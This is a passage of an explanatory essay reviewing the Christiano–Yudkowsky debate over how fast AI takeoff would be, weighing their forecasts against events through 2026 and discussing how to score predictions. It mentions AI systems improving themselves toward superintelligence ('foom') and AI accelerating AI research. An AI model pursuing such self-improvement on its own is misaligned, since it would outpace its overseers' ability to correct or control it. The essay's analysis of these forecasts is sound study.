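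Christiano also told Cotra and Yudkowsky some things that are easier to test. He said he would begin to think he was in the world Yudkowsky describes if AI looked technically able to do much more than it did in practice, or looked very clever but added little value. The events of 2026 partly match this. AI settled famous mathematical problems while world economic output stayed on its old trend. But AI companies' revenue has grown quickly, so customers evidently think they are getting some value from AI.

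Yudkowsky also asked for the least impressive thing that Christiano would rule out before a four-year doubling of the world economy. One of Christiano's answers was "automated researchers who can do ML experiments from 2020 without human input". AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic can now do parts of this work, though people still choose the problems. If agents can soon carry out whole projects of the 2020 kind on their own, Christiano's forecast will hold only if the world economy speeds up almost at once. He allowed such systems to appear at the beginning of the four-year doubling, but a doubling that fast requires growth of about 19 percent a year. This forecast tests the effect claim more directly than any of his others, and it is at some risk of being wrong.

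### What would count as a test

In the September conversation with Cotra, Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed that GPT-3 didn't really understand what was going on, but they disagreed about what would fix this. Christiano expected larger versions of the same network to be enough, perhaps with a different training objective. Yudkowsky expected that it would take a big change of architecture. The leading models that outsiders know about are still transformers, as GPT-3 was, and the largest recent change, the move to reasoning models in 2024, was mainly a change in training. This seems to favor Christiano's view. But the two never agreed on what counted as a big change, and Yudkowsky wouldn't name the changes he had in mind because he didn't want anyone to make them.

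Christiano's predictions could be just as hard to test. He expected that GPT-5 "would foom if you ask it but take a long time". GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and nobody has reported it improving itself to superintelligence. Because he didn't say how long it would take, it is hard to call him wrong.

Cotra also suggested that Christiano and Yudkowsky bet on how many benchmarks in a collection would rise faster than their trends over two or three years. Yudkowsky thought this would fail because he and Christiano would both forecast by extending existing trends. If he pointed out that AI was taking less and less time to go from human to superhuman level on each task, he expected Christiano to adopt that trend too. He was also wary of benchmarks because developers train their models to do well on them.

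Christiano complained that Yudkowsky was claiming credit he hadn't earned. Yudkowsky had said that events such as AlphaGo kept surprising people who accepted gradualist arguments, but he declined to name future events that would surprise them. Christiano argued that if the two views agree about everything until the end, neither can claim a better record before then. Yudkowsky replied that Christiano could publish his own forecasts without waiting for an opponent. Yudkowsky gave Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, some credit for clearly predicting the success of GPT-2 and GPT-3.

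Christiano proposed a method for scoring the two sides' forecasts, but it can't score someone who says only that surprises are common. It needs a probability for each possible surprise, and those were missing. Suppose Yudkowsky gives each of five surprises a 20 percent chance and Christiano gives each 5 percent. If none of them happens, Christiano's forecasts have done 2.4 times as well as Yudkowsky's. If exactly one happens, Yudkowsky's have done twice as well as Christiano's, even though four of the five surprises never came.

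The complaint is fair as a point about credit, but it doesn't show that Yudkowsky is wrong. He described his story as business as usual until the world starts to end sharply. Years of ordinary progress fit that story, so they count against it only to the extent that he would have expected more surprises.

### Later verdicts

Yudkowsky has since said he was wrong about how long AI would take to go from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein. This is a concession to gradualists, who expected AI to spend years passing through the range of human ability. But he also predicted in 2021 that AI would take less and less time to go from barely managing a narrow task to outdoing every human at it. In mathematics, AI went from its first Olympiad golds to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 16 months. Christiano had expected such progress to take years rather than decades, so he wouldn't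 have bet against the general pattern.

Another defender of fast takeoff found the smoothness of AI progress so far mildly surprising but irrelevant, because the old dispute was about what happens once AI can do AI research and improve itself. He was willing to bet at two to one that Christiano's central predictions would fail, and he doubted that the world economy would double at all before growth became much faster. A defender of gradual takeoff replied that AI was already doing perhaps a fifth of his work, and that he couldn't imagine a magical threshold between automating 99.99 percent of it and automating all of it.

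Observers disagree about whether takeoff has started. One argued that it hadn't, because AI had not visibly affected world output, so nobody could yet say whether takeoff would be slow. Another thought it had, because AI was already speeding up programming and mathematics. The first replied that if it had, Christiano would call it fast, because Christiano had expected the world to be visibly transformed before AI became extremely powerful.

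Defenders of fast takeoff say their predictions were always about the stage when AI speeds up AI research. METR found evidence from that stage: Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace, mostly because of AI. The speed-up appeared over months, and OpenAI's released models stayed level with Anthropic's. Both facts fit the gradualist view, but this is early evidence, since people were still doing or directing much of the research.
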